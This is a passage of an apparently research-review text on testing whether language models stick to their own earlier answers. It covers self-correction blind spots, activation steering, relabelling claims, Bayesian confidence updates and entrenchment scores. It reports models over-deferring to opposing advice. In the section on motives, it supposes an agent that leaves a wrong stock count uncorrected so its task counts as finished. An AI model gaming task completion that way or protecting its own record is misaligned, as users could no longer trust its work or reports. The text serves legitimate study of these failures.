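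Because the blind spot is a ratio, two very different models can have nearly the same value. Llama-3.1-8B corrected 18.1% of the user's errors on PRM800K-SC and 2.0% of its own, a blind spot of 0.89. Qwen3-14B corrected 99.6% of the user's errors on the shuffled objects and 9.6% of its own, a blind spot of 0.90. Attribution accounts for nearly all of Qwen3-14B's failures. Llama-3.1-8B fails on about 82% of the errors even when the user made them, and its failure rate rises by only 16 points when the errors are its own. The ratio should therefore always be reported with both correction rates.

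The two versions also differ in more than attribution. If a user writes a question and then a wrong answer, the model has to reply, and the message reads like a request to check the answer. If the wrong answer ends the model's own message, the task looks finished, and the model may stop. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate the role label from the position in the conversation, and so makes claims about "conversational role" but not about authorship. It would help to add a third version in which the wrong answer is a complete message from the model and the user then asks, in neutral words, whether it is right.

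The datasets also contain only wrong answers, so part of the gap could be a difference in criterion.

### What "Wait" and fine-tuning change

Tsui found that adding the word "Wait" after the error in the model's own text reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. "But" and "However" helped less. On GSM8K-SC, they raised the correction rate from 18.3% to about 61%, while "Wait" raised it to 79.6%. A model that corrects an error after one added word must already have been able to correct it.

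In ordinary text, though, "Wait" often comes just before a retraction, so it suggests to the model that something is wrong. The test included no correct answers, so it doesn't show how many of them the model would have changed to wrong ones after "Wait". That harm could be serious, as it was with the question "Are you sure?" in the previous section.

Tsui traces the blind spot to fine-tuning, the further training on example conversations that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Human writers and raters prefer polished answers, so the examples rarely include one that goes wrong and then recovers. To check this, Tsui counted words and phrases such as "Wait", "However" and "Hold on" in published fine-tuning datasets. In five datasets for ordinary assistants, the median example contained none, and at least 95% of examples contained at most one. In two datasets generated by reasoning models,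 the medians were 30 and 170. Reasoning traces are much longer than ordinary answers, which accounts for some of the difference, and words like "But" don't always mark a correction.

The fine-tuning experiment is better evidence. Tsui fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 reasoning traces that included corrections, and its average blind spot fell by 76.0%. More than 98% of the traces were not about mathematics, so the model probably learned a way of responding to its own errors rather than new mathematics.

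Some of the fall comes from a smaller denominator in the formula, because the fine-tuned model corrected fewer of the user's errors on two of the three datasets. On GSM8K-SC, its correction rate for the user's errors dropped from 65.2% to 55.6%. Its rate for its own errors rose from 1.9% to 36.3%, still far below the original model's 65.2% for the user's errors.

Models trained to write reasoning traces had small blind spots, and some had negative ones. The Qwen3 models allow a direct comparison because the same model can answer with or without a trace. Averaged over the three datasets, Qwen3-14B corrected 11.7% of the errors in its own text without a trace and 84.3% with one. Without a trace but with "Wait" added, it corrected 86.8%. The model is clearly able to correct most of these errors without a trace, but it seldom does so unless "Wait" is added.

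### A direction for conversational role

Tsui also looked for the effect of attribution inside two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers for each token, called activations, in a series of layers. Tsui recorded the activations at the last token of each error, once with the error in the model's text (h_own) and once with it in the user's (h_user), and averaged the difference over N items:

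d = (1/N) Σ (h_own − h_user)

The error is worded identically in both versions, so d represents how the change of role affects the activations. If this change suppresses self-correction, subtracting d while the model processes its own error should make the model respond more as it does to a user's error. Tsui subtracted d at layer 13, at strengths from 1 to 5.

On GSM8K-SC, subtracting d at strength 3 raised Llama-3.1-8B's correction rate for its own errors from 1.9% to 25.8%. Subtracting a random direction of the same size left the rate at 1.9%, and adding d reduced it to zero. Qwen2.5-7B's rate rose from 19.0% to 31.4% when d was subtracted, compared with 19.1% for a random direction. At strength 5, subtracting d closed about 47% of the gap between the correction rates for the model's own errors and the user's errors for Llama-3.1-8B, and 59% for Qwen2.5-7B.

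The direction computed from GSM8K-SC also raised correction rates on the other two datasets, except for Qwen2.5-7B on the trivial questions, where a random direction did about as well. The largest strength sometimes worked less well than a smaller one. On the trivial questions, Llama-3.1-8B's correction rate rose from 13.6% to 48.6% at strength 3, but only to 27.3% at strength 5. At strength 5, the model occasionally began by writing the marker that opens a new assistant message, as though it were replying to someone else.

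"Wait" hardly moves the activations along d. Its effect was equivalent to subtracting 0.09 of d in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.01 in Qwen2.5-7B. Tsui suggests that "Wait" instead works through associations that models learn from ordinary text, where the word often comes before a reconsideration. Its success therefore isn't evidence that the model had stopped treating the text as its own.

### Natural and injected errors

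The 64.5% figure comes from errors the experimenter put into the models' text. Tsui also tested three small models on natural errors from two published collections of model outputs. The models had left these errors in their answers, so the correction rate for their own text is 0% by construction. The blind-spot formula is uninformative here because it would give a value of 1 to any model that corrected even one error presented as the user's. Tsui instead reports the share of each model's own errors that it corrected when they were presented as the user's, which was between 4.3% and 10.8% depending on the model and the collection.

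These rates are far lower than those for injected errors. Llama-3.1-8B corrected 65.2% of the user's errors on GSM8K-SC but only 9.9% and 4.3% of its natural mathematics errors in the two collections. The problems weren't equally hard, but excluding the competition-level ones raises the 9.9% only to 12.4%, so most of the gap remains. The most likely reason is that models tend to make the errors they are bad at recognising. Tsui calls the 64.5% a property of the controlled design, not an estimate of how often models fail to correct themselves in use.

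Tsui treats the 4.3% to 10.8% as a lower bound on the share of errors that a model had the knowledge to catch. The range is weaker evidence about attribution, because it has no baseline in which the model tries the same errors again with the text still labelled as its own.

Injected errors make it possible to compare correction rates, because the experimenter can give every model the same error, choose errors the model can detect, and produce enough of them for statistical analysis.

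*Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* illustrates both these advantages and the drawbacks. In its experiments, seven models started solving mathematics problems, another model inserted a slip into the first 100 tokens, and the original model continued. A slip might turn 1.5 into 15 or "60% of $5" into "60% more than $5". On grade-school problems, Llama 3.3 70B reached the right answer 96.4% of the time without a slip and 43.1% with one. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 fell only from 96.4% to 89.3%, while the smallest model, Command R7B, fell from 88.0% to 10.8%.

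In another version, every model continued from an opening written by a different model, but the text was still presented as the continuing model's own. This varies the real author and keeps the label fixed, the reverse of Tsui's design. For six of the seven models, the success rate on the grade-school problems changed by less than five points. The exception, the reasoning model QwQ, succeeded 66.4% of the time after its own opening and 24.0% after the other model's. If QwQ were committed to its own text, it should have done worse after its own opening. The paper's explanation is that QwQ checks its work only when the preceding text is in its usual style.

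The paper warns that the inserted errors may make recovery "artificially simple". In one example, the problem stated that overtime pays 1.2 times the normal rate, and the inserted error changed this to 1.5 in the solution. Llama 3.3 70B corrected it by comparing the solution with the problem. A model that had misunderstood the problem would not have such an obvious mismatch to notice. The paper suggests a more realistic method, which uses the model's token probabilities to pick a wrong continuation that the model was likely to write. The online services used in the study did not provide these probabilities.

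Natural errors can still be useful once they have been sorted as described in the previous section. The experimenter keeps those the model reliably catches in isolation and presents them under both attributions. Few will remain, but a gap between the two attributions on these errors would be more relevant to ordinary use than a much larger gap on planted ones.

### Relabelling a claim in an agent's reasoning

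Chen and colleagues applied the test to the private reasoning of agents. They had a model work on a problem, added a wrong claim such as 5 × 16 = 96 to its reasoning, and let it continue for two more turns. They kept the tasks in which the model had not corrected the claim, 30 for each of 12 combinations of model and subject. The combinations covered nine models and three subjects, which were arithmetic and two kinds of logic puzzle.

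The model then received an instruction to audit its reasoning and explicitly identify anything that looked wrong. In the baseline, the claim appeared only in the model's own reasoning. In the four other conditions, a second copy of the claim appeared just before the instruction:

- as a user message
- as a user message that began with "Wait"
- as the result of a calculator tool
- in a memory block within a system message

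The wording of the claim was identical in all five conditions. A judge model decided whether each response explicitly identified the claim as wrong.

At least one of the four labels produced a significant gain in 10 of the 12 combinations, or 9 after correcting for the study's 48 comparisons. The gains ranged from 23 to 93 percentage points. Llama-3.3-70B had the largest, on ordering puzzles, where it flagged 0% of errors in the baseline and 93.3% when the claim reappeared as a user message. Claude Sonnet 4 went from 53.3% to 93.3% on arithmetic. In the two combinations without a significant gain, the models already flagged 67% and 77% of errors in the baseline, which left less room for improvement.

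The effect depended on which outside source the claim seemed to come from. In 30 arithmetic tasks, Llama-3.3-70B flagged the error 26 times when it appeared in a memory block, 18 times when it appeared in a user message and once when it appeared as a calculator result. If the model simply distinguished its own text from everyone else's, all three labels should have helped. Chen and colleagues suggest that a label works best when the source would normally supply that kind of claim.

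Differences in chat software can also mislead the experimenter. The chat format for Gemma-3-12B has no tool role, so the software dropped the calculator message, which made that condition identical to the baseline. The result was therefore not evidence that the calculator label had failed.

### Flagging an error and abandoning it

The models often abandoned the wrong claim without saying it was wrong. In the arithmetic baseline, Qwen2.5-72B explicitly rejected the wrong claim in 5 of 30 tasks but gave the correct final answer in 23. Llama-3.3-70B never explicitly rejected it but gave the correct final answer in 21. Relabelling changed the number of correct final answers by −4 to +5 out of 30, and none of these changes was statistically significant.

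Commitment means keeping a conclusion, and a model that writes 5 × 16 = 96 and then answers 60 hasn't kept it. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models lack "addressability", the ability to name and reject a specific claim in their reasoning. That is a defect for a developer who wants a record of every error, but it differs from holding on to a wrong answer. An experimenter studying commitment should score final answers as well as explicit objections.

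Another experiment by Chen and colleagues bears more directly on commitment. They took tasks that the models had solved, inserted a wrong claim, and counted how often the models adopted it in their final answers. On arithmetic, Qwen2.5-72B adopted the claim in about 83% of tasks when it appeared in the model's own reasoning and in at most 3.3% when it appeared under an outside label. The 83% rate is hard to reconcile with the audit baseline, where the same model answered 23 of 30 tasks correctly. The tasks and prompts differed between the two experiments, and we don't know which difference was responsible.

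The protection from an outside label was also fragile. When Chen and colleagues added an instruction to treat the memory block as true without checking it, Qwen2.5-72B adopted the wrong claim in 70% of tasks.

### How much comes from pointing at the error

A weakness of the relabelling experiment is that part of the gain may come from showing the model where to look. The wrong claim appears only once in the baseline, buried in the model's reasoning, but every relabelled condition repeats it immediately before the audit instruction.

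Chen and colleagues tested this with Qwen2.5-72B on arithmetic. They varied how they presented the second copy, from a plain repetition in the model's own reasoning, through unlabelled brackets and tags, to system messages with different tags. The table combines these tests with the main results for the same model and tasks.

| Presentation of the second copy | Errors flagged, out of 30 |
|---|---|
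| No second copy (baseline) | 5 |
| In the model's own reasoning | 7 |
| In a system message with a meaningless tag | 9 |
| In brackets, with no role label | 10 |
| After "NOTE:", with no role label | 11 |
| In a neutral tag, with no role label | 12 |
| As a user message | 13 |
| As a calculator result | 13 |
| In a system message tagged "note" | 15 |
| In a system message tagged "context" or "reference" | 16 |
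| In a system message tagged "retrieved" | 19 |
| In a system message tagged "memory" | 21 |

Repeating the claim in the model's own reasoning added only 2 flags, which could be chance, while the memory block added 16. Chen and colleagues base their argument on this contrast because both conditions have the same number of copies of the claim in the same position.

In the other rows, however, setting the claim apart from the reasoning, with no role label, brought the count to between 10 and 12, compared with 13 for the user message. For this model, then, most of the gain from a user message seems to come from separating the claim from the surrounding text. Attributing it to the user added little or nothing. But the "unlabelled" copies still had to be part of some message, so they may have carried an implicit attribution.

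The system role didn't explain the rest of the gain either. A system message with a meaningless tag did no better than the unlabelled copies, and the count rose only when the tag was a word such as "note", "retrieved" or "memory". The model seems to respond to what the tag suggests about the text, for example that it is a stored record that might need checking. This is still an effect of attribution, but a more specific one than whether the text is the model's own or someone else's.

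These comparisons involve one model, one subject and 30 tasks, so a difference of one or two flags is not meaningful. Qwen2.5-72B, the model under test, was also the judge. A second judge agreed with it on 92.5% of a sample of responses from five models, but on only 82.5% of the sampled responses from Qwen2.5-72B. When the two judges disagreed, Qwen2.5-72B nearly always gave the more favorable verdict.

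All the claims in the relabelling experiment were wrong. Chen and colleagues did not test how often the model rejects a correct claim after relabelling, so the gains could partly reflect a lower criterion for rejecting claims. A better design would put a second copy of the claim in every condition, including the baseline, and separate it from the reasoning in the same way each time. Only the stated source would vary. Half of the claims would be correct, so the experimenter could compute d′ and c for each source.

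The models tested in these experiments date from 2025 or earlier, so the size of the gap in the models of late 2026 has to be measured separately. The results for reasoning models suggest that it may be smaller. DeepSeek-R1 flagged every error in every condition in 57 trials by Chen and colleagues, and most of the reasoning models in Tsui's study had little or no blind spot. But the gap persisted in Qwen3-30B, which, with reasoning switched on, flagged 53.3% of the errors in the baseline and 83.3% when the claim appeared in the memory block. Outside researchers can't easily run Tsui's version on many commercial models, because most providers don't let users write the start of the model's reply.

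### A gap does not reveal a motive

If a model reliably corrects an error in someone else's text but leaves the same error in its own, and a good control has ruled out differences in prompting, the model is committed to what it wrote. The test can't show whether this commitment is habitual or motivated, because a habit tied to the role label and a goal of protecting the model's own record would both produce this difference.

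The evidence so far favours habit. The blind spot appears even on questions such as 1 + 1, where a model seems to have nothing to gain from the answer 3. It shrinks after fine-tuning on corrections in unrelated subjects, and it nearly disappears when Qwen3-14B switches to its reasoning mode. A motive is still possible, because a developer who rewards a model for seeming competent might teach it to protect its record even on trivial questions, and training on corrections might weaken that goal along with the habit. The role direction doesn't rule out a motive either, because a model that protected its own record would also need to represent which text is its own.

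A model with no blind spot may still have a motive to leave an error uncorrected. If the agent whose task counts as finished once the stock exceeds 70 wants the task finished, it has as much reason to accept a colleague's 76 as its own. It would leave the error uncorrected under both attributions, so its blind spot would be zero. An experimenter who ran only this test might attribute the failure to limited ability, even though the agent had rejected 76 in an isolated question that didn't mention the threshold.

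## Hiding the first answer and measuring how beliefs change

A model that corrects an error in the user's message but not in its own may trust its own text too much or the user's too little. The two correction rates don't show which, because there is no correct value to compare either one with. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, gives a correct value for the model's revised confidence. The experimenter asks a question, records the model's confidence in its answer, and asks again with advice from a source of known reliability. The first answer stays visible in half of the runs and is replaced by a placeholder in the other half. In the pencil example, the second conversation would contain either "76" or "xx".

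Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) did this in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, using questions about the latitude of cities. The figures here come from the July 2025 preprint, and some may differ in the version *Nature Machine Intelligence* published in 2026.

### How far confidence should move

Suppose a model chooses between two options and is 80% confident in its choice. An adviser who is right 70% of the time then picks the other option. If the model's choice is right, the adviser had a 30% chance of disagreeing with it. If the choice is wrong, the adviser had a 70% chance of disagreeing. Bayes' rule combines these figures:

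P(right | adviser disagrees) = (0.80 × 0.30) / (0.80 × 0.30 + 0.20 × 0.70) = 0.24 / 0.38 ≈ 0.63

The model should become less confident but keep its answer. If the adviser had agreed, the model's confidence should have risen to 0.56 / 0.62 ≈ 0.90. In general, a model facing one opposing adviser should switch only if the adviser's accuracy is higher than the model's own confidence.

The calculation assumes that the adviser's mistakes are independent of the model's. If the two tend to be right and wrong on the same questions, disagreement is weaker evidence that the model is wrong, and its confidence should fall less. This matters for Kumaran and colleagues' experiment because their prompt described the adviser as another model trained on exactly the same dataset.

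Bayes' rule also needs a calibrated starting confidence, meaning that answers given with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. Kumaran and colleagues took this confidence from token probabilities, which were too extreme in their main model, Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google. They corrected this by dividing the model's raw scores by 3.3 before converting them to probabilities, which turns 0.99 into 0.80. They chose the divisor using 40,000 separate questions.

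Asking the model how confident it is would be simpler but riskier. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had models answer questions and rate their confidence, then later decide whether to give the answer to a user or say "I don't know". In four models without reasoning traces, the stated ratings predicted that later decision better than they predicted whether the answer was right. Calibrated token probabilities predicted both equally well or nearly so, and they separated right answers from wrong ones better than the stated ratings did. An experimenter who put stated confidence into Bayes' rule would be measuring commitment with a number that itself tracks commitment.

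### Showing and masking the first answer

Each question in the main experiment offered two latitudes for a city, for example 16.8 or 25.3 for Ban Pa Sak. Gemma 3 12B chose the right one about 75% of the time. In the second message, the experimenters told Gemma that another language model had answered the same question. They gave that model's accuracy (from 50% to 100% in steps of 10) and an answer that agreed with Gemma's, disagreed with it or was masked. They had invented this adviser, so they could set its accuracy and answer. Two ways of displaying the first answer, three kinds of advice and six levels of accuracy made 36 conditions, and Gemma answered 2,000 questions in each.

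The masked condition is possible because a language model has only the text in front of it. It would be impossible with human subjects, who remember what they answered. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) illustrates this with a game in which a model had to choose secretly among ten options. Its later answers were spread across all ten, which suggests that it had not stored a choice. When the conversation contained a choice labelled as secret, the model gave that option about 99.9% of the probability.

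Gemma changed its first answer in 32.5% of trials when that answer was hidden and in 13.1% when it was visible. Kumaran and colleagues call this a choice-supportive bias, a term from research on people's tendency to judge an option more favourably once they have chosen it. These percentages are averages over three different situations, which the table shows separately. Its last two columns give the average difference between Gemma's final confidence in its first answer and the confidence that Bayes' rule prescribes.

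| Advice | Changed answer, masked | Changed answer, visible | Confidence against Bayes, masked | Confidence against Bayes, visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | about 12% | 0% | 0.00 | +0.21 |
| Agrees | near 0% | 0% | +0.05 | +0.09 |
| Disagrees | 85.0% | 39.2% | −0.30 | +0.09 |

The "about 12%" is calculated from the overall average, since each kind of advice had the same number of trials. It is how often Gemma switched just from answering again, because of random sampling and small changes in the prompt.

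The first row is the best evidence of commitment because it involves no advice. When its answer was hidden, Gemma's confidence almost exactly matched Bayes' rule. When the answer was visible, its confidence was 21 points too high on average and Gemma never switched answers, although it had no new information about the city.

When the adviser disagreed, Gemma lost far too much confidence if its answer was hidden, but seeing its answer raised its confidence and offset the loss. In the larger Gemma 3 27B, the two errors almost cancelled. Its average confidence was 34 points below the Bayesian figure with the answer hidden and within one point of it with the answer visible. If the experiment had included only the visible version, the model would have seemed to weigh advice almost perfectly.

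The other models differed in how much seeing their first answer reduced switching after opposing advice. OpenAI's o1-preview, which reasons before it answers, switched in 81.8% of trials with opposing advice when its answer was masked and 36.2% when it was visible, though it answered only 150 questions per condition. GPT-4o switched only slightly less often when its answer was visible (83.8%) than when it was masked (87.9%). Without advice, it switched in 0.7% of trials with the answer visible and 35.2% with it masked. A small DeepSeek model did not respond to the advice, so Kumaran and colleagues did not analyse it further.

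### Three alternative explanations

Kumaran and colleagues ran three further experiments to find out why a visible answer has this effect. To test whether the model simply copies the visible answer without rereading the question, they asked it which of two two-digit numbers was even and, in some trials, replaced its answer with the wrong one. The model abandoned the planted wrong answer in 74.5% of trials but changed its own answer in only 8.8%, so it was still reading the question.

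However, the even-number task is so easy that the model always gets it right. If the model copies only when it is unsure, it would pass this control and could still copy its answers about latitudes, which it gets wrong a quarter of the time. It also kept the planted answer in about a quarter of the trials. Some of those cases may be due to the advice, because the average covers all three kinds of advice.

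Gemma might also favour its visible answer because that answer is in the conversation, while its knowledge of real latitudes is stored in its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Kumaran and colleagues tested this by inventing cities with four-letter names and listing 400 of them with their latitudes in the prompt. The model changed its answer in 33.2% of trials when its first answer was hidden and 17.2% when it was visible, and this bias didn't differ significantly in size from the original one. A single recent answer may still be easier to use than one entry in a list of 400, so the control doesn't fully rule out this explanation.

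The third experiment attributed the first answer to another model of similar size, which connects this test to the relabelling experiments in the previous section. The effect disappeared. The model changed the answer in 31.3% of trials when the answer was masked and 33.2% when it was visible. The difference was not significant.

This is hard to explain as a simple pull from earlier text. In the prompt Kumaran and colleagues print, the new attribution appears only in the user's second message, so the earlier answer apparently stayed where it was in the conversation, and one sentence about who wrote it was enough to remove its influence.

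But the new message changed more than authorship. It said that the other model's accuracy was unknown, while the original message did not mention the accuracy of the first answer. It also invited the model to change "the original answer of LLM 1" instead of its own. A cleaner version would give the same accuracy for both authors or leave it out for both.

### Too much weight on opposing advice

With its answer hidden, Gemma 3 12B reduced its confidence after opposing advice by 2.58 times as much as Bayes' rule prescribes, whereas a model stubbornly defending its conclusion should have discounted that advice. In the worked example, that ratio would lower confidence from 0.80 to about 0.37 instead of 0.63, and the model would switch answers. The ratio was 3.40 for Gemma 3 27B and 2.44 for GPT-4o. Even with its answer visible, Gemma 3 12B overreacted by a factor of 2.0 after Kumaran and colleagues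 subtracted the boost from seeing it.

These ratios are undefined when an adviser is right 50% of the time on a two-option question, because the advice provides no information and Bayes' rule prescribes no change. They are also unstable when the prescribed change is small. The confidence at which Gemma was equally likely to keep or drop its answer is a clearer measure. Kumaran and colleagues estimated it from 10,000 questions per condition with the answer masked.

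| Adviser's accuracy | Confidence at which Gemma switched half the time | Confidence at which Bayes' rule says to switch |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.77 | 0.50 |
| 60% | 0.92 | 0.60 |
| 70% | 0.96 | 0.70 |

Gemma usually gave up an answer it held with 70% confidence when an adviser with chance-level accuracy disagreed. This looks more like deferring to the adviser than defending its own answer. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that training on human ratings may be the cause, since it can reward a model for going along with other people's views. They distinguish their result from ordinary sycophancy because supporting advice had only 1.1 times the effect it should have had.

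Part of that asymmetry arises because a model that starts at 0.80 confidence can lose 80 points but gain only 20. Suppose it treated all advice as 2.5 times as strong as it is, measured in log-odds (the logarithm of the odds of being right). With a 70%-accurate adviser, its confidence would then fall by 2.8 times the prescribed amount after disagreement but rise by only 1.7 times the prescribed amount after agreement. The measured ratio after agreement is only 1.1, so there is probably a real asymmetry too, but a smaller one than the two measured ratios suggest.

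A model can change its answer without changing its belief. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) distinguishes recomputing a response, changing conversational role and changing an internal commitment. Gemma may have reconsidered the latitude, or it may have inferred that a user who reports disagreement expects a different answer. The Bayesian calculation applies only if Gemma reconsidered the latitude.

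### Is it rational to trust your own earlier answer?

An earlier answer can be good evidence. Someone who looked up a city on a map yesterday, wrote down its location and has since forgotten it should trust the note. Kumaran and colleagues cite a similar theory of human confidence, in which people treat their own choices as a proxy for the evidence behind them. A reasoning model may be in the same position if the software removes its long reasoning trace from the conversation, because the answer summarises work that the model would have to repeat.

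Gemma 3 12B was not in this position, because it answered in a single step. The question and the weights that produced its first answer were still available the second time. The model drew that answer at random from the same probabilities that gave its starting confidence, so seeing it again added no information about the city. Raising confidence because of it counts the same evidence twice.

Even a model that made this mistake should have gained less than 21 points. If Gemma treated its first answer as independent evidence from a source that is right 75.6% of the time, its confidence should have risen from 0.80 to about 0.93, or 13 points. This comparison is rough because the gain would be larger from a lower starting point.

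The third control also counts against the evidence explanation. Another model's answer is probably better evidence than a repeat of the tested model's own answer, because the other model is less likely to make the same mistakes. Yet the other model's answer had no detectable effect on the tested model, while its own answer had a large one. The tested model was told that the other model's accuracy was unknown, which might justify some caution but hardly the whole difference.

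Kumaran and colleagues attribute the bias to "a drive for self-consistency", a phrase from research on people. In one experiment they cite, participants decided which way a field of moving dots was drifting and then estimated the exact direction, and their estimates were biased towards the direction they had chosen. One proposed explanation is that committing to one interpretation saves mental effort and simplifies planning, since people usually can't undo their actions. Another is that people avoid regret by strengthening their belief in what they chose.

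These explanations attribute people's consistency to a benefit it might bring. The experiments on Gemma show that the model favours its own answers but identify no such benefit, so the word "drive" describes the pattern without explaining it. Nothing in the task made 16.8 degrees more useful to the model than 25.3, and the bias fits habitual commitment at least as well as it fits a motive. It would be evidence of a motive if the bias grew when the prompt gave the model a reason to appear consistent and shrank when the prompt gave it a reason to appear open-minded.

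A similar bias appears when the model didn't choose the first answer. Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, put a one-word answer, Yes or No, into the model's turn and measured how it shifted the answer to a different question about the same thing. For example, the model might be given an answer to "Is chess a sport?" and then asked "Is chess physically demanding?" The forced answer affected the second answer in 22 open-weight models. Removing one direction from the models' activations left at most 17% of the effect, while removing a random direction left most of it.

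Armstrong's main prompt asked the model to answer as a randomly selected adult in an opinion survey. A realistic respondent would give consistent answers, so some of the consistency may come from playing the role well, although Armstrong also ran a version with an ordinary assistant prompt. The forced answers show that a model can be swayed by a position it never reached itself, provided the position appears in its own turn. This is easier to explain as a habit of continuing the text than as the model defending a conclusion it values.

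### Measuring entrenchment without an answer key

To compare a model's belief changes with the updates Bayes' rule requires, the experimenter must know how reliable the advice is. When a model reasons about whether a bill will pass, nobody can say exactly how much each argument should change its estimate. But Bayes' rule has a consequence that the experimenter can check without knowing this or the right answer.

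In the worked example, before the adviser speaks, the model should assign probability 0.38 to the adviser disagreeing and 0.62 to the adviser agreeing. Its confidence should then be about 0.63 if the adviser disagrees and 0.90 if the adviser agrees. The average is 0.38 × 0.63 + 0.62 × 0.90 ≈ 0.80, the confidence it started with. A Bayesian reasoner never expects new evidence to move its confidence in a particular direction, because if it expected to become more confident, it should already be more confident, and likewise for less. Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a martingale.

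He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turned this into a test for language models. They recorded the probability that a model's reasoning assigned to an outcome early on (b_prior) and later (b_posterior), and fitted a straight line across many questions:

b_posterior − b_prior = β₀ + β₁ · b_prior + ε

ε is the part of each change that the line doesn't explain. The Martingale Score M is the estimated slope β₁, which should be close to 0 for a Bayesian reasoner. A positive M means that outcomes the model already thought likely gain probability relative to those it thought unlikely, which He and colleagues call belief entrenchment. With an M of 0.1, probabilities that start at 0.9 might rise by 0.04 on average while those that start at 0.1 fall by 0.04.

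They used three kinds of question:

- forecasts of future events from Metaculus and Polymarket
- contested opinions from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, where people ask others to challenge their views
- decisions on whether a machine learning conference would accept a paper, based on its abstract and reviews

Six models (GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1, DeepSeek V3, Gemini 2.0 Flash and two versions of Llama 4) either reasoned step by step or debated a copy of themselves that took the opposite side. They received no special instructions, instructions to consider that they might be wrong, or instructions to argue only for their existing belief.

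With step-by-step reasoning, M was positive in 51 of 54 combinations. It averaged 0.037 for forecasts, 0.086 for paper decisions and 0.103 for contested opinions. These figures are per reasoning step, so the effect could accumulate over a long trace. Telling models to be critical of their own opinion hardly helped: M averaged 0.072 with that instruction and 0.075 with no instructions. DeepSeek R1, the only one of the six models trained to write long reasoning traces, was significantly less entrenched than the others, which is consistent with reasoning models having smaller blind spots.

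The results for debate are mixed. On forecasts, none of the 18 debate scores differed significantly from zero. A combined analysis led He and colleagues to conclude that debate reduces entrenchment, but on paper decisions debate scored higher than step-by-step reasoning in 13 of the 18 direct comparisons.

A positive score went with worse forecasts. He and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower is better, and always answering 0.5 gives 0.25. For forecasts made with step-by-step reasoning, their fitted line gave a Brier score slightly better than 0.25 at an M of 0 and worse than 0.25 at an M of 0.04. The relationship held after they controlled for model, prompt, question type and reasoning method. They describe it as causal, but their evidence comes from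 comparing different set-ups, and something else about a set-up could make reasoning both more entrenched and less accurate. They also say they did not establish the link for paper acceptance decisions, perhaps because those decisions are themselves unreliable.

### Why a positive score is not proof of attachment

The first difficulty is that M partly measures how the reasoning changes a reader's beliefs, not only those of the model that wrote it. He and colleagues had GPT-4o read the reasoning and assign a probability after each step. They prompted it to judge as an "independent third-party observer", and it gave its first probability before reading any reasoning. Some of the entrenchment could therefore be GPT-4o's. Other judges broadly agreed with it, with correlations between 0.72 and 0.88, though the two human judges rated at most 20 problems each. The judges could also agree because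 they share a bias.

Underconfidence could also produce a positive score. Suppose a model starts at 0.6 on events that happen 80% of the time and at 0.4 on events that happen 20% of the time. If its reasoning then uncovers the outcome of every event, its average probability rises to 0.8 in the first group and falls to 0.2 in the second. M would be 2, far higher than any score in the study, although the model has become perfectly accurate. The proof that M should be 0 averages over the model's own expectations, so it applies to real questions only if the starting probabilities are well calibrated. The link with worse forecasts makes underconfidence an unlikely explanation for forecasting, but it remains possible for contested opinions, which have no correct answers to check against.

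The instructions to argue only for the existing belief were partly a check that the score works, since they should raise M. But on paper decisions with step-by-step reasoning, three of the six models had a negative M under these instructions, the only negative scores among the 54. So a model can follow instructions to be one-sided and still get a score that suggests the opposite. The negative scores may have arisen because one-sided arguments against acceptance lowered the probability most for papers that started with the highest probabilities.

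A positive score, even if well measured, doesn't show whether a model gathers evidence poorly or is attached to its first answer. A model that starts with 0.7 confidence that a bill will pass may think only of reasons why it will, because its opening sentence makes those reasons more likely to come next. Each reason justifies a small rise in confidence, so no single step is unreasonable, yet an observer could predict the direction from the start. Or the model may think of objections but give them too little weight. Both produce a positive score. A third model may lack the knowledge to come up with objections, which would be a capability limit.

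*When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (Prasad and Nguyen, 2025) uses another check that needs no answer key. Ten models held 60 three-round debates and privately rated their chance of winning after every round. Only one side can win, so two high ratings in the same debate show that at least one debater is overconfident. This check has a similar weakness, because a debater could be overconfident either because it missed the strength of the other side's case or because it favoured its own. The ratings are also stated confidence, which may reflect commitment more than accuracy.

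To test whether the model gathers evidence selectively or weighs it unevenly, the experimenter can give it the same prewritten arguments for and against the bill in every run, so that it only has to assess them. If the slope falls to zero, the model had been gathering evidence selectively. If the slope remains, the model is weighing the evidence unevenly, and the experimenter can then mask the opening opinion, as Kumaran and colleagues masked the first answer. If the slope then disappears, that is evidence of commitment to the opening opinion. If it persists, the cause is probably what the model already believed about the question or how the judge reads the arguments.

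## Raising the cost of being wrong

A person may miss a slip while adding up a shopping list but would probably catch the same slip in a tax return, where a mistake is expensive enough to justify a second look. The fourth test checks whether a language model behaves the same way. The experimenter raises the accuracy stakes, meaning the penalty for a wrong final answer, and keeps the problem and the evidence the same. For the pencil question, the experimenter might add to the prompt that a correct stock count earns one point and a wrong one loses ten. If the model now reliably finds the mistake in 5 × 16, it was able to find it before and didn't look hard enough.

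### When to answer and when to check

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses L points, and abstaining (replying "I don't know") earns 0. If the model's answer has a probability p of being right, answering earns p − (1 − p)L on average. This is at least 0, the score for abstaining, when

p ≥ L / (1 + L)

A model should therefore answer only if its confidence is at least 50% when L is 1, about 91% when L is 10, and 99% when L is 100.

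Abstaining does nothing to repair an error, so a test of self-correction also needs a rule for checking. A check helps only if the answer is wrong, which has probability 1 − p, and if the check then finds and repairs the error, which has probability d. The model then avoids the loss L. Checking again is worthwhile when

(1 − p) × d × L > cost of a check

Suppose a model is 90% confident in its answer, a check repairs half of its errors, and each check deducts 0.2 points. If a wrong answer loses L = 1 point, a check saves 0.1 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.05 points on average, so the model should not check. If L = 10, a check saves 0.5 points on average, so the model should check. The average saving equals the deduction at L = 4.

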